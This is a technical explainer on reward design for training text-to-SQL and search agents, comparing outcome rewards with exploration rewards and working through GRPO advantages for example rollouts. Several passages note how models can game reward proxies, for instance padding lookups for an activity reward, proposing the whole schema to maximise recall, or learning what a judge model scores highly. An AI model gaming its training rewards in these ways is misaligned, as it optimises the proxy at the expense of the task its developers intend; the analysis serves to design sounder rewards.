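# Separate rewards for exploration and for the final result in training code and query agents

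## How a model is trained to look things up before it writes a query

Language models that write code or database queries usually have to look things up before they can answer. For example, a model may have to find the file that contains a bug before fixing it, or find out which database tables record last year's sales before reporting them. Developers often train such models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the behaviour in the better-scoring attempts more likely. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the first step to the submitted answer. An exploration action is a step that only gathers information, such as listing tables or opening a file.

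The score for a rollout can depend on the final answer alone, which makes it an outcome reward. It can also include an exploration reward, which a program computes from the exploration actions or their results. Anyone who trains code, search or database agents has to decide whether to reward exploration and how to keep that reward from undermining the one for a correct answer. Database queries make a good starting point because a program can easily check both the answer, by running the query and comparing results, and the exploration, by identifying which tables the query needed.

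### Questions, schemas and gold queries

Text-to-SQL is the task of translating a question in ordinary language into SQL, the standard language for querying relational databases. A relational database keeps its data in tables with named columns, and its schema is the description of those tables and columns and of the links between them. A small invented sales database will serve as the example from here on. It has five tables and twenty columns:

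```
customers   (customer_id, name, region, email)
orders      (order_id, customer_id, order_date, amount)
order_lines (order_id, product_id, quantity)
products    (product_id, name, category, price)
staff       (staff_id, name, office, hire_date, manager_id)
```

The question is: what was the total value of the orders that customers in the North region placed in 2023? This query answers it:

```
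SELECT SUM(orders.amount)
FROM orders
JOIN customers ON orders.customer_id = customers.customer_id
WHERE customers.region = 'North'
  AND orders.order_date BETWEEN '2023-01-01' AND '2023-12-31'
```

The query uses two of the five tables and five of the twenty columns. Text-to-SQL datasets pair each question with a reference query like this one, called the gold query. Running the gold query gives the correct result, and parsing its text gives the tables and columns that an ideal search would have found.

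The usual measure of success is execution accuracy. Li, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?*, define it as the share of questions for which the model's query and the gold query return identical results:

EX = (1/N) · Σₙ 1[V̂ₙ = Vₙ]

Here N is the number of questions, Vₙ is the result of the gold query for question n, V̂ₙ is the result of the model's query, and the bracket counts 1 if the two results are equal and 0 if they differ. The query's wording doesn't affect the score, which is appropriate because SQL allows many ways to request the same data.

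Two benchmarks dominate the field. For *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), eleven students wrote 10,181 questions and 5,693 distinct queries over 200 databases. The test databases are separate from the training databases, so a model cannot succeed by memorising one schema. *Spider* also replaces abbreviated column names such as "stu_id" with readable ones such as "student id". BIRD, by Li and colleagues, is deliberately messier. Its 12,751 question-query pairs cover 95 databases with 33.4 gigabytes of data, and many questions depend on how the database stores a value. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 54.89% on BIRD's test set, compared with 92.96% for people. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) lists 81.67% as the best published test result.

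Yu and colleagues pointed out at the start that execution accuracy can credit a wrong query that returns the right result by luck. If every 2023 order in the sales database came from the North, a query that ignored the region would still return the correct sum. The gold queries can also be wrong. Dave and colleagues describe an audit of BIRD training questions by the developers of ReViSQL, who found annotation errors in 61.1% of the instances they examined and errors in the gold query itself in 52.1%. When the developers trained on corrected data with the algorithm unchanged, accuracy rose by 8.2 to 13.9 points. An outcome reward that depends on gold queries is therefore much noisier than it looks, and so is any exploration reward whose list of needed tables comes from those queries.

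### Reading the schema or finding it

Most text-to-SQL systems receive the whole schema along with the question. *TRUST-SQL* (Jian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the Full Schema Assumption and contrasts it with an Unknown Schema setting, where the model starts with only the question, any hint that comes with it, and a tool for querying the database. The assumption is harmless for a database with twenty columns, but the databases in Spider 2.0, a benchmark of business workflows, often have more than a thousand, most of them irrelevant to any one question. Real schemas also change over time.

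Taking the schema away makes the task harder, but how much harder depends on the model. Jian and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, scored 46.3% on BIRD's development set when its prompt contained the schema and 29.3% when it had to find the schema itself. Among larger models they tested with the same protocol, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 69.3% to 67.3% and GLM-5.1 from 63.2% to 47.1%. After they trained Qwen3-4B to explore, it scored about the same without the schema (64.9%) as with it (64.8%).

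A schema also leaves out some of the values stored in a database. One BIRD question asks for the phone numbers of directly charter-funded schools that opened after the start of 2000. In a case that Jian and colleagues describe, the model without the schema listed the tables, read their definitions, and then looked up the values in a column named "Charter Funding Type". It found the entry "Directly funded" and used it in its query. When given the full schema, the model skipped the lookups, did not retrieve that value, and returned the phone numbers of all charter schools regardless of funding. The case shows that writing a correct query can require looking up stored values as well as table names. However, it is a single example chosen by the researchers, and the aggregate scores show no general advantage for hiding the schema.

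*ReEx-SQL* (Dai, Xie and colleagues, 2025) takes a middle position. It puts a filtered schema with some sample values into the prompt and still lets the model run exploratory queries. The model gets up to ten interactions per rollout, and each returns the column headers and at most three rows. "Exploration" can therefore mean discovering a database from scratch or checking a few values in one whose outline the model already has.

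Jian and colleagues describe the harder version as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard formalism for acting step by step on incomplete information. The hidden state is the full schema. At each step t the model chooses an action aₜ on the basis of its context cₜ, which consists of the question, the history of the interaction so far, and a store of verified schema knowledge that is empty at the start. The database returns an observation, and the context grows. The actions come in four kinds:

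- **Explore:** query the database for information about itself. In the sales example, the model might list the tables, then read the columns of `orders` and `customers`, then check which values `region` takes.
- **Propose:** commit to a list of tables and columns that the model has actually seen and regards as relevant.
- **Generate:** write a candidate query from that list and run it.
- **Confirm:** submit the final query.

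The model may loop back, for instance to explore again after a candidate query returns an odd result. It is trained to maximise its expected total reward, E[Σₜ γᵗ r(cₜ, aₜ)], where γ is a discount factor for later steps. The designer chooses the rewards in this expression, and can set r to zero everywhere except at the last step or also reward the proposal.

### Two meanings of exploration

In text-to-SQL, the exploration that concerns designers happens inside a single rollout, when the model opens tables and samples rows before it commits to an answer. The word has an older meaning in reinforcement learning, where it ordinarily refers to trying varied behaviour during training to find out what is rewarded, as opposed to exploitation, which is repeating what has already been rewarded. In that older sense, a model explores if its rollouts for the same question differ from one another. *Token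 Hidden Reward* (2025) uses the older sense in its subtitle, which includes "Exploration-Exploitation".

Gathering information within a rollout and varying between rollouts can each happen without the other. A model that runs the same five lookups in every rollout gathers plenty of information but tries nothing new, while a model that guesses a different query each time without opening a table varies its rollouts but gathers no information. Papers sometimes use "exploration" for both. Jian and colleagues, for example, call lookups schema exploration and call differences between sampled rollouts "exploration diversity". From here on, exploration means gathering information within one rollout. Variety between rollouts still matters, because training can only reinforce a lookup that some rollout made.

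### From a reward to an update

Both Jian and colleagues and Dai and colleagues train with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. An older method, PPO, needs a second network of roughly the same size as the model to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO drops that network and compares attempts with each other. For each question the model produces a group of G rollouts (64 in *DeepSeekMath*, eight in both SQL systems), and each rollout i receives a reward rᵢ. Its advantage is

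Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

that is, its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. A rollout that did better than its siblings has a positive advantage, and one that did worse has a negative one.

The update then works on tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. For each token, the objective multiplies the advantage by the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced the rollout. Maximising the objective makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule removes any further gain in the objective from moving a probability too far in one update, and a penalty term lowers the objective as the model moves away from a fixed reference copy.

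Because the advantage is relative, the same correct answer can have a much larger advantage in one group than in another. If one rollout in a group of eight is correct and rewards are simply 1 or 0, the correct rollout has an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that when nearly all answers to a question are correct or nearly all are incorrect, the standard deviation shrinks and the advantages grow. If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, none deviates from the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. Jian and colleagues therefore ran each candidate question eight times before training and discarded those with six or more correct answers, which left 11,642 of 18,078.

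The design of exploration rewards depends heavily on which tokens share an advantage. In standard GRPO, every token that the model wrote in rollout i gets the same advantage Aᵢ, so training pushes the probabilities of the request to list the tables, the reasoning, the proposal and the final query in the same direction with the same weight. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a version that scores each reasoning step and sets a token's advantage to the sum of the normalised rewards of the steps that end at or after it. That version needs a way to score steps, which outcome-only training lacks.

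A rollout also contains text that the database returned. Training code excludes this text from the loss with a mask that is 1 for the model's own tokens and 0 for everything else. *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (2025) explains that without the mask, the model would learn to generate the content of search results instead of learning when and how to search. Dai and colleagues mask the results of SQL queries in the same way. The measured benefit comes from question answering with a search engine. *ZeroSearch* (2025) found that a three-billion-parameter model averaged 36.07 over seven datasets with the mask and 34.53 without it, a modest gain. *Search-R1* (2025) also found steadier training and consistently better results with the mask. The mask only determines which tokens get an advantage, so the lookups and the final query still share the same one.

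### Five rollouts for one question

Suppose the model makes five attempts at the question about the North region, and the designer uses the outcome reward of Jian and colleagues: 1 if the final query returns the correct result, 0.2 if it runs but returns something else, and 0 if it fails to run. (They add a small bonus for following the required format, which the example leaves out.)

| Rollout | What it looks up | Final query | Reward | Advantage |
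|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Exactly the two tables and five columns it needs | Correct | 1 | +1.21 |
| B | The same two tables and five columns | Forgets the 2023 condition and sums all years; runs | 0.2 | −0.65 |
| C | Only `orders`; never opens `customers` | Sums all regions; runs | 0.2 | −0.65 |
| D | All five tables and all twenty columns, and proposes the lot | Correct | 1 | +1.21 |
| E | `customers`, but not `orders`; guesses at a column `order_total` | Fails, because the column does not exist | 0 | −1.11 |

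The mean reward is 2.4 / 5 = 0.48. The squared deviations add up to 0.928, so the population standard deviation, which divides by five, is √0.1856 ≈ 0.431. A and D get (1 − 0.48) / 0.431 ≈ +1.21, B and C get (0.2 − 0.48) / 0.431 ≈ −0.65, and E gets (0 − 0.48) / 0.431 ≈ −1.11.

In B the search was flawless and the mistake was in the query. In C the search failed, and no query over `orders` alone could have selected customers by region. Yet both rollouts have the same reward and so the same advantage, and the update makes B's good lookups less likely by as much as C's bad ones. A and D share the higher reward, so the update reinforces their search habits equally, although in A the model stopped once it had found what it needed and in D it read the entire database description.

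The middle value of 0.2 does not separate the two members of either pair. It does separate E from B and C, because E's query does not run, but that difference is in the final query. With a plain reward of 1 or 0, the numbers would be +1.22 for A and D and −0.82 for the other three.

An outcome reward does carry some information about exploration. Lookups like those in A and B allow a correct query and lookups like C's do not, so over thousands of groups the better search should earn a higher reward on average. Even in this one group, A and B together average +0.28 against C's −0.65. The problem with B and C is therefore noise, which more rollouts can reduce, though they take more computing time. More rollouts do not help with A and D, because if reading out the whole schema leads to a correct answer as often as a careful search does, the two have the same expected reward. This hardly matters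 on a database of twenty columns, but a habit of reading the whole schema that training has reinforced on small databases may fail on one with a thousand columns.

Some developers know this and still reward only the final result. Those who want to reward exploration as well have to decide what that reward should measure, which tokens it should affect, and whether a rollout like B, with a perfect search and a wrong answer, should receive it.

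## What an exploration reward measures

An ideal exploration reward would be high whenever a lookup gave the model information it needed and did not already have. A training program cannot observe this directly, so it has to compute a proxy. Designers have tried counting the lookups, comparing what the model found with the gold query, checking whether the retrieved text contains the answer, tracking the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, and using another model as a judge. Each of these can be high when the model has learned nothing, though for different reasons.

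### Counting lookups

Activity, meaning the number of exploration actions in a rollout, is the cheapest measure. Dai and colleagues base the exploration reward of ReEx-SQL on it:

```
R_expl = 0      if any exploratory query is a duplicate
         1      if the final query is correct
         σ(n)   otherwise
```

Here n is the number of interactions with the database, and σ is a sigmoid function, which rises with n towards 1. With the standard sigmoid, σ(n) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ⁿ), a rollout with a wrong final query receives 0.73 after one interaction, 0.95 after three and 0.99 after five. The idea is that more exploration might have helped a model that got the answer wrong, whereas one that got it right had evidently explored enough. Apart from the rule about duplicates, exploration changes the reward only when the final query is wrong, so this is a failure-gated reward.

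The formula does not depend on what the database returned. In the sales example, a model could query the first row of `staff`, then the first two rows, then the first three. Because these are three different queries, a wrong answer would still earn 0.95, even though none of them is relevant to orders from the North.

ReEx-SQL adds this reward to four others, which cover the output format, the execution of the final query, its word-for-word match with the gold query, and its choice of tables and columns. In the base configuration, a perfect rollout earns 6.6. The exploration reward has a weight of 0.5, so the difference in reward between one lookup and five is about 0.13. ReEx-SQL also varies the weights and reports the results on BIRD's development set. The efficiency score in the last column compares the running time of the model's queries with that of the gold queries.

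| Configuration | Exploration weight | Execution accuracy (%) | Efficiency score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5 | 60.9 | 70.8 |
| No exploration reward | 0 | 59.2 | 69.3 |
| Higher exploration weight | 2.0 | 62.0 | 69.4 |
| Higher format and execution weights | 0.5 | 62.3 | 70.1 |
| All five weights equal | 1.0 | 62.3 | 73.8 |
| Best configuration | 2.0 | 63.4 | 72.3 |

Removing the exploration reward lowers accuracy by 1.7 points, or about 26 of the roughly 1,500 questions. Dai and colleagues removed four components one at a time, and this was the smallest loss (removing the execution reward lowers accuracy by 6.5 points). Quadrupling the exploration weight raises accuracy by 1.1 points and lowers efficiency by 1.4 points. Dai and colleagues report a single figure for each configuration, with no repeated training runs or error bars, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

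The exploration reward changed how often the models looked things up. The number of interactions fell late in training without the reward and rose with the higher weight. But the configuration with higher format and execution weights led to fewer interactions and still scored slightly better than the one with the higher exploration weight, so it is hard to say that the extra lookups helped. In the version published in 2026, Dai and colleagues report a main result of 65.3% on BIRD, 2.6 points above a baseline. This comparison doesn't isolate the reward's effect either, because the baseline model also lacked the ability to query the database while it reasoned.

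### Overlap with the gold query

A program can check the content of the lookups if it knows which tables and columns the question required. Let G be the set of tables and columns in the gold query and P the set that the model found. The usual comparisons are:

```
exact match = 1 if P = G, otherwise 0
recall      = |P ∩ G| / |G|
precision   = |P ∩ G| / |P|
Jaccard     = |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|
```

Recall is the share of the needed items that the model found, and precision is the share of the found items that were needed. Jaccard similarity is the number of items that were both needed and found, divided by the number that were needed, found or both, so missing items and extra items both lower it. For the question about the North region, G has seven members: two tables and five columns.

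What the reward measures depends largely on where P comes from. Jian and colleagues take it from the model's explicit proposal and require an exact match. ReEx-SQL takes it from the final query and rewards recall. *Reasoning-SQL* (Pourreza, Talaei and colleagues, 2025) also uses the final query, but rewards Jaccard similarity. A reward computed from the final query is a partial outcome reward, because a model that guessed the right table names without looking would get the same reward as one that checked them. Taking P from the proposal helps only if the model cannot propose what it hasn't seen. Even then, the model may memorize the training databases. BIRD's training set has 9,428 questions on only 70 databases, so each schema comes up about 135 times on average.

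Recall has an obvious weakness, which is that a model can get full marks by proposing the whole schema. Precision has the opposite one, since a single correct table is enough for a perfect score. Jian and colleagues also tried a graded reward that is zero unless recall is complete and then rises with precision. Another remedy comes from work on tool selection, where a program must decide how many of the available tools to show to a language model. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, reward a successful shortlist of K tools by

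reward = −log₂ P_rand(K)

where P_rand(K) is the probability that a random shortlist of the same length would have succeeded. An unsuccessful shortlist earns nothing. If there is one correct tool among 500, the reward is about 7 bits for a successful list of three and about 2 bits for a successful list of 100.

The same formula applies to tables. A random choice of two tables from the five in the sales database includes both `orders` and `customers` one time in ten, so a model that proposes only those two earns log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. If it proposes those two and a third, the probability is 3/10 and the reward is 1.7 bits. If it proposes all five, the probability is 1 and the reward is zero, which removes the incentive to propose every table.

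Repantis and colleagues tested the reward only on tools. On a set of 370 tools, a small agent trained with it included the correct tool 90.3% of the time while showing about seven tools on average, compared with 90.8% for a fixed list of 50. On a larger benchmark, an agent trained with F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) as the reward stopped after about 1.5 tools and found the right one in 47.6% of cases, compared with 61.9% for the agent trained with the chance-corrected reward. A strong penalty for extra items can therefore make a model stop searching too early. A fixed list of five did better overall than either agent, at 64.7%, but missed every tool ranked sixth or lower.

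### Correct queries that use other tables

All the overlap measures treat the gold query as the only way to answer the question, but there is often another. Suppose that `amount` in the sales database always equals the quantities in an order multiplied by the product prices. Then this query is also correct:

```
SELECT SUM(order_lines.quantity * products.price)
FROM orders
JOIN customers   ON orders.customer_id = customers.customer_id
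JOIN order_lines ON orders.order_id = order_lines.order_id
JOIN products    ON order_lines.product_id = products.product_id
WHERE customers.region = 'North'
  AND orders.order_date BETWEEN '2023-01-01' AND '2023-12-31'
```

This query returns the same sum as the gold query and earns the full outcome reward. It uses fourteen tables and columns, including six of the seven in G, so exact match is 0, recall is 6/7 ≈ 0.86 and precision is 6/14 ≈ 0.43. The graded reward of Jian and colleagues would also be zero, because the query never uses `amount` and recall is incomplete. A model that found this query through careful exploration would score no better on exact match than one that had opened a single irrelevant table. Execution accuracy avoids this problem because it compares results, but an overlap reward reintroduces it.

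Errors in the gold query can also make both rewards wrong. Suppose the annotator forgot the region, so that the gold query sums all orders from 2023 and refers only to `orders`, `order_date` and `amount`. Rollout C from the earlier example, which never opened `customers`, now has an exact match and a "correct" result, while rollout A, which answered the question properly, has neither. Because both rewards depend on the same faulty query, their agreement doesn't confirm that either is right, though a designer might think it does.

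Some errors affect only one of the rewards. Dai and colleagues reproduce a question about posts created on 21 July 2010, but its hint gives a date range ending on 21 July 2012. A gold query that followed the hint could name the right table and column and still return the wrong count. That would make the outcome reward unreliable without affecting the overlap reward.

Pourreza and colleagues tried to remove bad examples before training by discarding the BIRD questions that both Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o had flagged as incorrect. This removed 15% of the questions, leaving 8,026 of 9,428. The ReViSQL developers found a far higher error rate in their audit, so many faulty gold queries probably remained.

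Overlap with tables and columns also does not account for stored values. If `region` contained "N" instead of "North", the model would have to sample the column to find out, and this lookup would add nothing to P. The charter-school question from BIRD depended on such a lookup.

### Retrieved text that contains the answer

Search agents answer questions from documents, and there is usually no list of the documents that they ought to find. A common substitute is to test whether the correct answer appears in the retrieved text. *SIGHT*, a method for training search agents, applies the test to passages that the model marks as evidence. As *SIGHT* (2026) defines it, the reward is

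R = 0.2 · 1[the correct answer appears in the marked evidence]

and a rollout can earn this partial credit even when its final answer is wrong. *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar test to the search results themselves and adds up the coverage over successive searches. For long answers it replaces the yes-or-no test with F1 between the words of the answer and those of the results. It calls this reward "information gain", although the formula does not compare the model's knowledge before and after a search.

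The test is easy to run and needs no human judgement about which documents are relevant, but it accepts accidental matches. A page that mentions 1971 for an unrelated reason passes the test for any question whose answer is 1971, and long results have more chances to match than short ones. In *SIGHT*, the model itself writes the marked passages, so it could include an answer it remembers or guesses.

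The test works poorly for databases. The total for the North region is a sum that appears in no row of any table, so reading the schema or sampling rows would not reveal it. The test succeeds only once an exploratory query already computes the answer that the final query should return. It can also succeed for irrelevant reasons. In an example from Dai and colleagues, the question is whether average unemployment was higher in 1995 or 1996. The model's exploratory query returned 3.07 and 3.79 in columns it had named `avg_1995` and `avg_1996`. The correct answer, "1996", appears in the second column's name and would have appeared there whatever the two numbers were.

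### The rise in the answer's probability

Information gain comes closer to the ideal because it compares the model before and after a step. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, compute it by feeding the correct answer to the model after every turn and recording how probable the model finds it. If the answer a has L tokens, its average log-probability after turn t is

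ℓₜ = (1/L) · Σⱼ log π(aⱼ | q, o≤ₜ, a<ⱼ)

where q is the question, o≤ₜ is everything in the rollout up to turn t, and a<ⱼ is the part of the answer before token j. The reward for the turn is the change:

IGₜ = ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁

If a search raises the probability of a one-token answer from 0.02 to 0.10, the gain is ln 5 ≈ 1.61. If the next search returns a misleading page and the probability drops to 0.05, the gain is −0.69. The total is 0.92, the same as for a direct move from 0.02 to 0.05. A repeated search that leaves the probability unchanged earns nothing. Rewards for activity, overlap and answer matching cannot go below zero, so none of them can penalise a misleading result in this way. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) uses a related measure and describes a case in which the search engine returned text about a song instead of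 the magazine in question, and the reward was −0.915.

The name "information gain" is slightly misleading, because in information theory it means a reduction in uncertainty over all possible answers, whereas this reward concerns the probability of one answer that the trainer already knows is correct. *IG-Search* (2026) makes this point about its own version in a footnote.

A gain can occur even when the search returned nothing useful, because the text up to turn t includes the model's own reasoning, and a correct guess written there makes the answer more probable. *IG-Search* partly corrects for this. It replaces the retrieved documents and the model's digest of them with those from randomly chosen searches for other questions, then measures how much more probable the answer is with the real ones. A guess written before the search is present in both versions and mostly cancels out.

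A small gain can be ambiguous too. *Dr. Free* (2026), which uses information gain to reward a model for writing practice questions, notes that the gain is small either when the passage doesn't help or when the model already knew the answer. For a search agent, a low reward in the second case may do little harm, since the search was unnecessary.

The reward also depends on which model's probability is measured. Wang and colleagues use the model in training, as does the more recent *A²TGPO* (2026), so the same search can earn a different reward later because the model has changed. *CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) uses a frozen copy, which keeps the reward for a given piece of evidence fixed. Dou trained a three-billion-parameter model to choose and read documents for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. Rollouts with correct answers accumulated an average gain of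 4.06, compared with 2.10 for rollouts with wrong answers. The measure is therefore related to success, but failed rollouts still collected about half as much. Some of them may have been like rollout B, with good evidence and a bad final step, but an average cannot show how many.

Dou's model reached an F1 of 0.518 on the test questions, against 0.430 for the best checkpoint trained with the outcome reward alone. The gain is weak evidence that the measure captures information. The outcome-only run later collapsed because all its rollouts earned the same penalty for bad formatting, which left no advantage to learn from. Dou argues that per-turn rewards prevented this by keeping the rewards within a group different, but many other varying rewards might have done the same. His groups had only two rollouts each, which makes ties more likely.

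Applying information gain to SQL requires deciding what counts as the "answer". If it is the result, such as a total of 48,200, reading the schema will hardly make that number more probable, because the model would have to work out the sum without running a query. If it is the text of the gold query, finding `orders.amount` will make that text more probable, but finding the equally good route through `order_lines` may not, which is again the problem of alternative queries. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) acknowledges the general limitation that the measure relies on a reference answer and does not directly suit tasks with many valid responses. *IG-Search* averages the log-probability over the valid answers when it has a list of them. This is practical for variants of a name but less so for SQL queries, which can have very many equivalent forms.

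### A judge model's verdict

A language model can also read each lookup in context and label it, for instance as useful, redundant or irrelevant. The developers of Fathom-DeepResearch, a web-search agent, use labels of this general kind. If a useful call counts as 1 and any other as 0, a simple reward is the share of useful calls:

R = (number of calls that the judge labels useful) / (number of calls)

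A judge can recognise steps that a formula misses, such as a lookup of stored values or a sensible detour through `order_lines`. But it may accept a pointless lookup if the model gives a convincing reason.

Pourreza and colleagues use a judge more cautiously. It scores only final queries that returned the wrong result, comparing them with the gold query for logic, structure and meaning. They chose the weights so that no wrong query could receive a higher total reward than a correct one. This limits the effect of the judge's mistakes, but the judge depends on the gold query, so errors in that query can distort its scores.

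When a model gets higher scores from the judge that supplied its reward, it may only have learned what that judge scores highly. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) describes two checks for this. The experiment trains a model to write answers from a fixed set of documents, and a judge scores the answers on a seven-level scale for how well they use the documents. The first check is to have a different, stronger model score the answers again. The second is to look separately at questions where all the documents come from one original source. No truthful answer to such a question can score above level 3, so a higher score means that either the judge was wrong or the model had learned to present copies of one report as independent confirmation. The experiment scores answers, but a designer could check labels for lookups in much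 the same way, using databases that lack the table a question needs.

### The five rollouts again

The table below gives scores for the five rollouts from the earlier example. Assuming the model lists the tables once and then opens them one at a time, A and B take three lookups, C and E take two, and D takes six. In C the model proposes `orders` with `order_date` and `amount`, and in E it proposes `customers` with `customer_id` and `region`. The activity column uses the ReEx-SQL formula, and the last column gives the scores a careful judge would assign if they considered listing the tables useful.

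| Rollout | Activity | Exact match | Recall | Precision | Judge: share useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: good search, correct query | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: good search, wrong query | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C: incomplete search, wrong query | 0.88 | 0 | 0.43 | 1 | 1 |
| D: whole schema, correct query | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.5 |
| E: incomplete search, query fails | 0.88 | 0 | 0.43 | 1 | 1 |

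The outcome reward does not distinguish B from C or A from D. Exact match distinguishes both pairs, which is a good reason to use it when the gold query is right and is the only reasonable route. Recall distinguishes only B from C, and precision only A from D. Activity gives B slightly more than C, but only because B involved one more lookup, and looking up `staff` instead would have earned the same score.

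The judge's score for C reflects the two lookups the model made, both of which were useful. The fault was a lookup it never made, and labels for individual calls cannot capture an omission unless the judge also assesses the search as a whole. Counting the useful calls instead of taking their share would put B ahead of C, three to two, but would leave A and D equal.

### When there is no gold query

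Overlap is the only one of these measures that requires a gold query by definition. Answer matching and information gain require a correct answer, which for SQL could be the correct result without the query. A plain count of lookups requires neither a gold query nor a correct answer, though the ReEx-SQL version needs the correct result to tell right answers from wrong ones. A judge can work from only the question and the rollout, but it makes more mistakes.

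If the correct result is known but no correct query is, a program could parse the queries from all the rollouts that returned that result and accept any of their sets of tables as a match. This would also allow for different sets of tables that lead to the same result. It would fail when no rollout succeeds, which is when an exploration reward would be most useful, and it would sometimes accept the tables from a query that returned the right result by luck.

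When even the result is unknown, a reward can depend on how a finding changes what the model does next. *InfoPO*, a method for agents that have to question users about incomplete requests, credits a turn when the feedback measurably changes the probabilities of the agent's next actions. In the sales example, discovering that `region` contains "N" instead of "North" would change the model's next query and so earn a reward without a gold query. A misleading result would also change the next query, so a reward based only on the change would credit it too.

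## The case for rewarding exploration separately, and when it changes the goal

Every available measure of exploration can be wrong, so a designer who adds one to the training reward needs a reason to think that the outcome reward is not enough. The usual argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Exploration is worth only what it adds to the final result.
2. Early in training the model uses information badly, so good exploration often goes unrewarded.
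3. Therefore exploration needs a reward of its own.

If the first premise is right, the final result is still the goal, and the exploration reward should only help the model learn faster, without changing which behaviour is best. Many exploration rewards do change which behaviour is best, and the best-known kind that doesn't has no effect in standard GRPO.

### What exploration is worth

Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, write the first premise as a formula. They study agents that train on many related problems in order to adapt quickly to a new one. The agent spends one episode exploring the new problem and then uses what it found. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the aim is to find an exploration policy and a task policy that together maximise

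J(π_exp, π_task) = E[V_task(τ_exp; μ)]

Here μ is the problem, τ_exp is the record of the exploration, and V_task is the task policy's expected reward given that record. In the sales example, μ would be the database and the question, τ_exp the results of the lookups, and V_task the probability of a correct query. J has no separate term for exploration, so exploration affects J only through V_task.

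The premise fits text-to-SQL, with one qualification. The formula rates rollouts A and D equally because both ended in a correct query. Someone who prefers A's narrower search must care about something the formula leaves out, such as the number of lookups or performance on larger databases. Those concerns are sensible, but adding a reward for them is a deliberate change to the goal, and the designer has to decide how much accuracy to give up for it.

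### Agents trained on answers alone

If the second premise is true, agents trained on the outcome reward alone should search badly. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, checked for this in question answering. They trained the three- and seven-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen2.5 to use a search engine, rewarding them only when the answer exactly matched a reference answer. They tested the agents on seven datasets and flagged every rollout in which the agent never searched, repeated a query, or sent an invalid one, such as a blank.

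| Model | Rollouts | Search results contained the answer (%) | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Flawed | 43.2 | 19.8 |
| 3B | Clean | 64.5 | 52.0 |
| 7B | Flawed | 37.4 | 17.4 |
| 7B | Clean | 67.9 | 56.9 |

The smaller agent's rollouts had such a flaw 23.4% of the time, so training on answers had not taught it to search well. But the flaws may not have caused the wrong answers, because hard questions may produce both. For example, an agent may repeat a query because its first search found nothing. Suppose that agents answer 60% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones correctly, however they search. If 90% of the flawed rollouts and 20% of the clean ones are on hard questions, the flawed rollouts will score 15% and the clean ones 50%. This is roughly the gap in the table, even though the way agents search has no effect on their answers in this example.

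The accuracy figures are also difficult to reconcile with each other. Clean rollouts made up 76.6% of the smaller agent's total, so at 52.0% they alone would bring its overall exact match to 39.9%, but Wang and colleagues report 36.0%. The true gap may therefore be smaller than the table suggests. (The recall figures, in the third column, do average to the overall 59.5% that they report.)

Another of their experiments suggests that the flaws were at least partly symptoms. They trained an agent first on a search reward and then on answers, and in one version they subtracted 0.2 from the search reward whenever a rollout contained a flaw. The penalty made the agent's behaviour more stable, but its average exact match fell from 36.3% to 34.7%. Most searches that missed the answer had none of these flaws, which appeared in only a third of the smaller agent's failed searches and a fifth of the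 larger agent's.

*MENTOR* (Choi, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a more drastic failure in small models that use Python tools to solve mathematics problems. An eight-billion-parameter model rewarded only for correct answers used the tools less and less. A stricter reward, which required the model to follow a larger model's sequence of tool calls, kept it using tools but led to more and more invalid calls. The paper's own method rewards the model for using the same set of tools as the larger model, in any order, as well as for correct answers and valid calls.

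A model can often solve a mathematics problem without a tool, and dropping tools that it uses badly may be reasonable, so the first result doesn't prove that outcome rewards destroy exploration. Training on answers alone still raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on six mathematics benchmarks from 21.3% to 26.1%, compared with 28.6% for the method of Choi and colleagues. A model that must find a hidden schema can't skip lookups so easily. The closer parallel in text-to-SQL is a model that already has the schema in its prompt and could stop checking stored values.

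### Learning to search and learning to answer

Liu and colleagues explain such failures as a chicken-and-egg problem, using the example of a robot cook. Finding the ingredients leads to reward only if the robot can already cook with them, but it can learn to cook only once it finds them. If a poor task policy gets little reward after a good search, training makes the good search less likely, and the task policy then has even less useful information to learn from.

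In the sales database, for example, suppose a model early in training writes a correct query 5% of the time after looking up both tables, because it handles the longer context badly, and 8% of the time when it guesses common names such as `orders` and `amount`. With practice, its success rate after lookups would rise to 80%. But the outcome reward currently favours guessing, so training removes the lookups before the model gets that practice. Sampling more rollouts would not help, because it would only measure the two current success rates more precisely.

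A milder problem arises when lookups already help but success is rare. If the success rate is 5% with lookups and 1% without, the average reward favours lookups, but a group of eight rollouts that all use them still has a 0.95⁸ ≈ 66% chance of containing no successes. Equal rewards leave no advantage to learn from, so about two thirds of these groups would provide no training signal, however good their searches were. More rollouts or easier questions would help.

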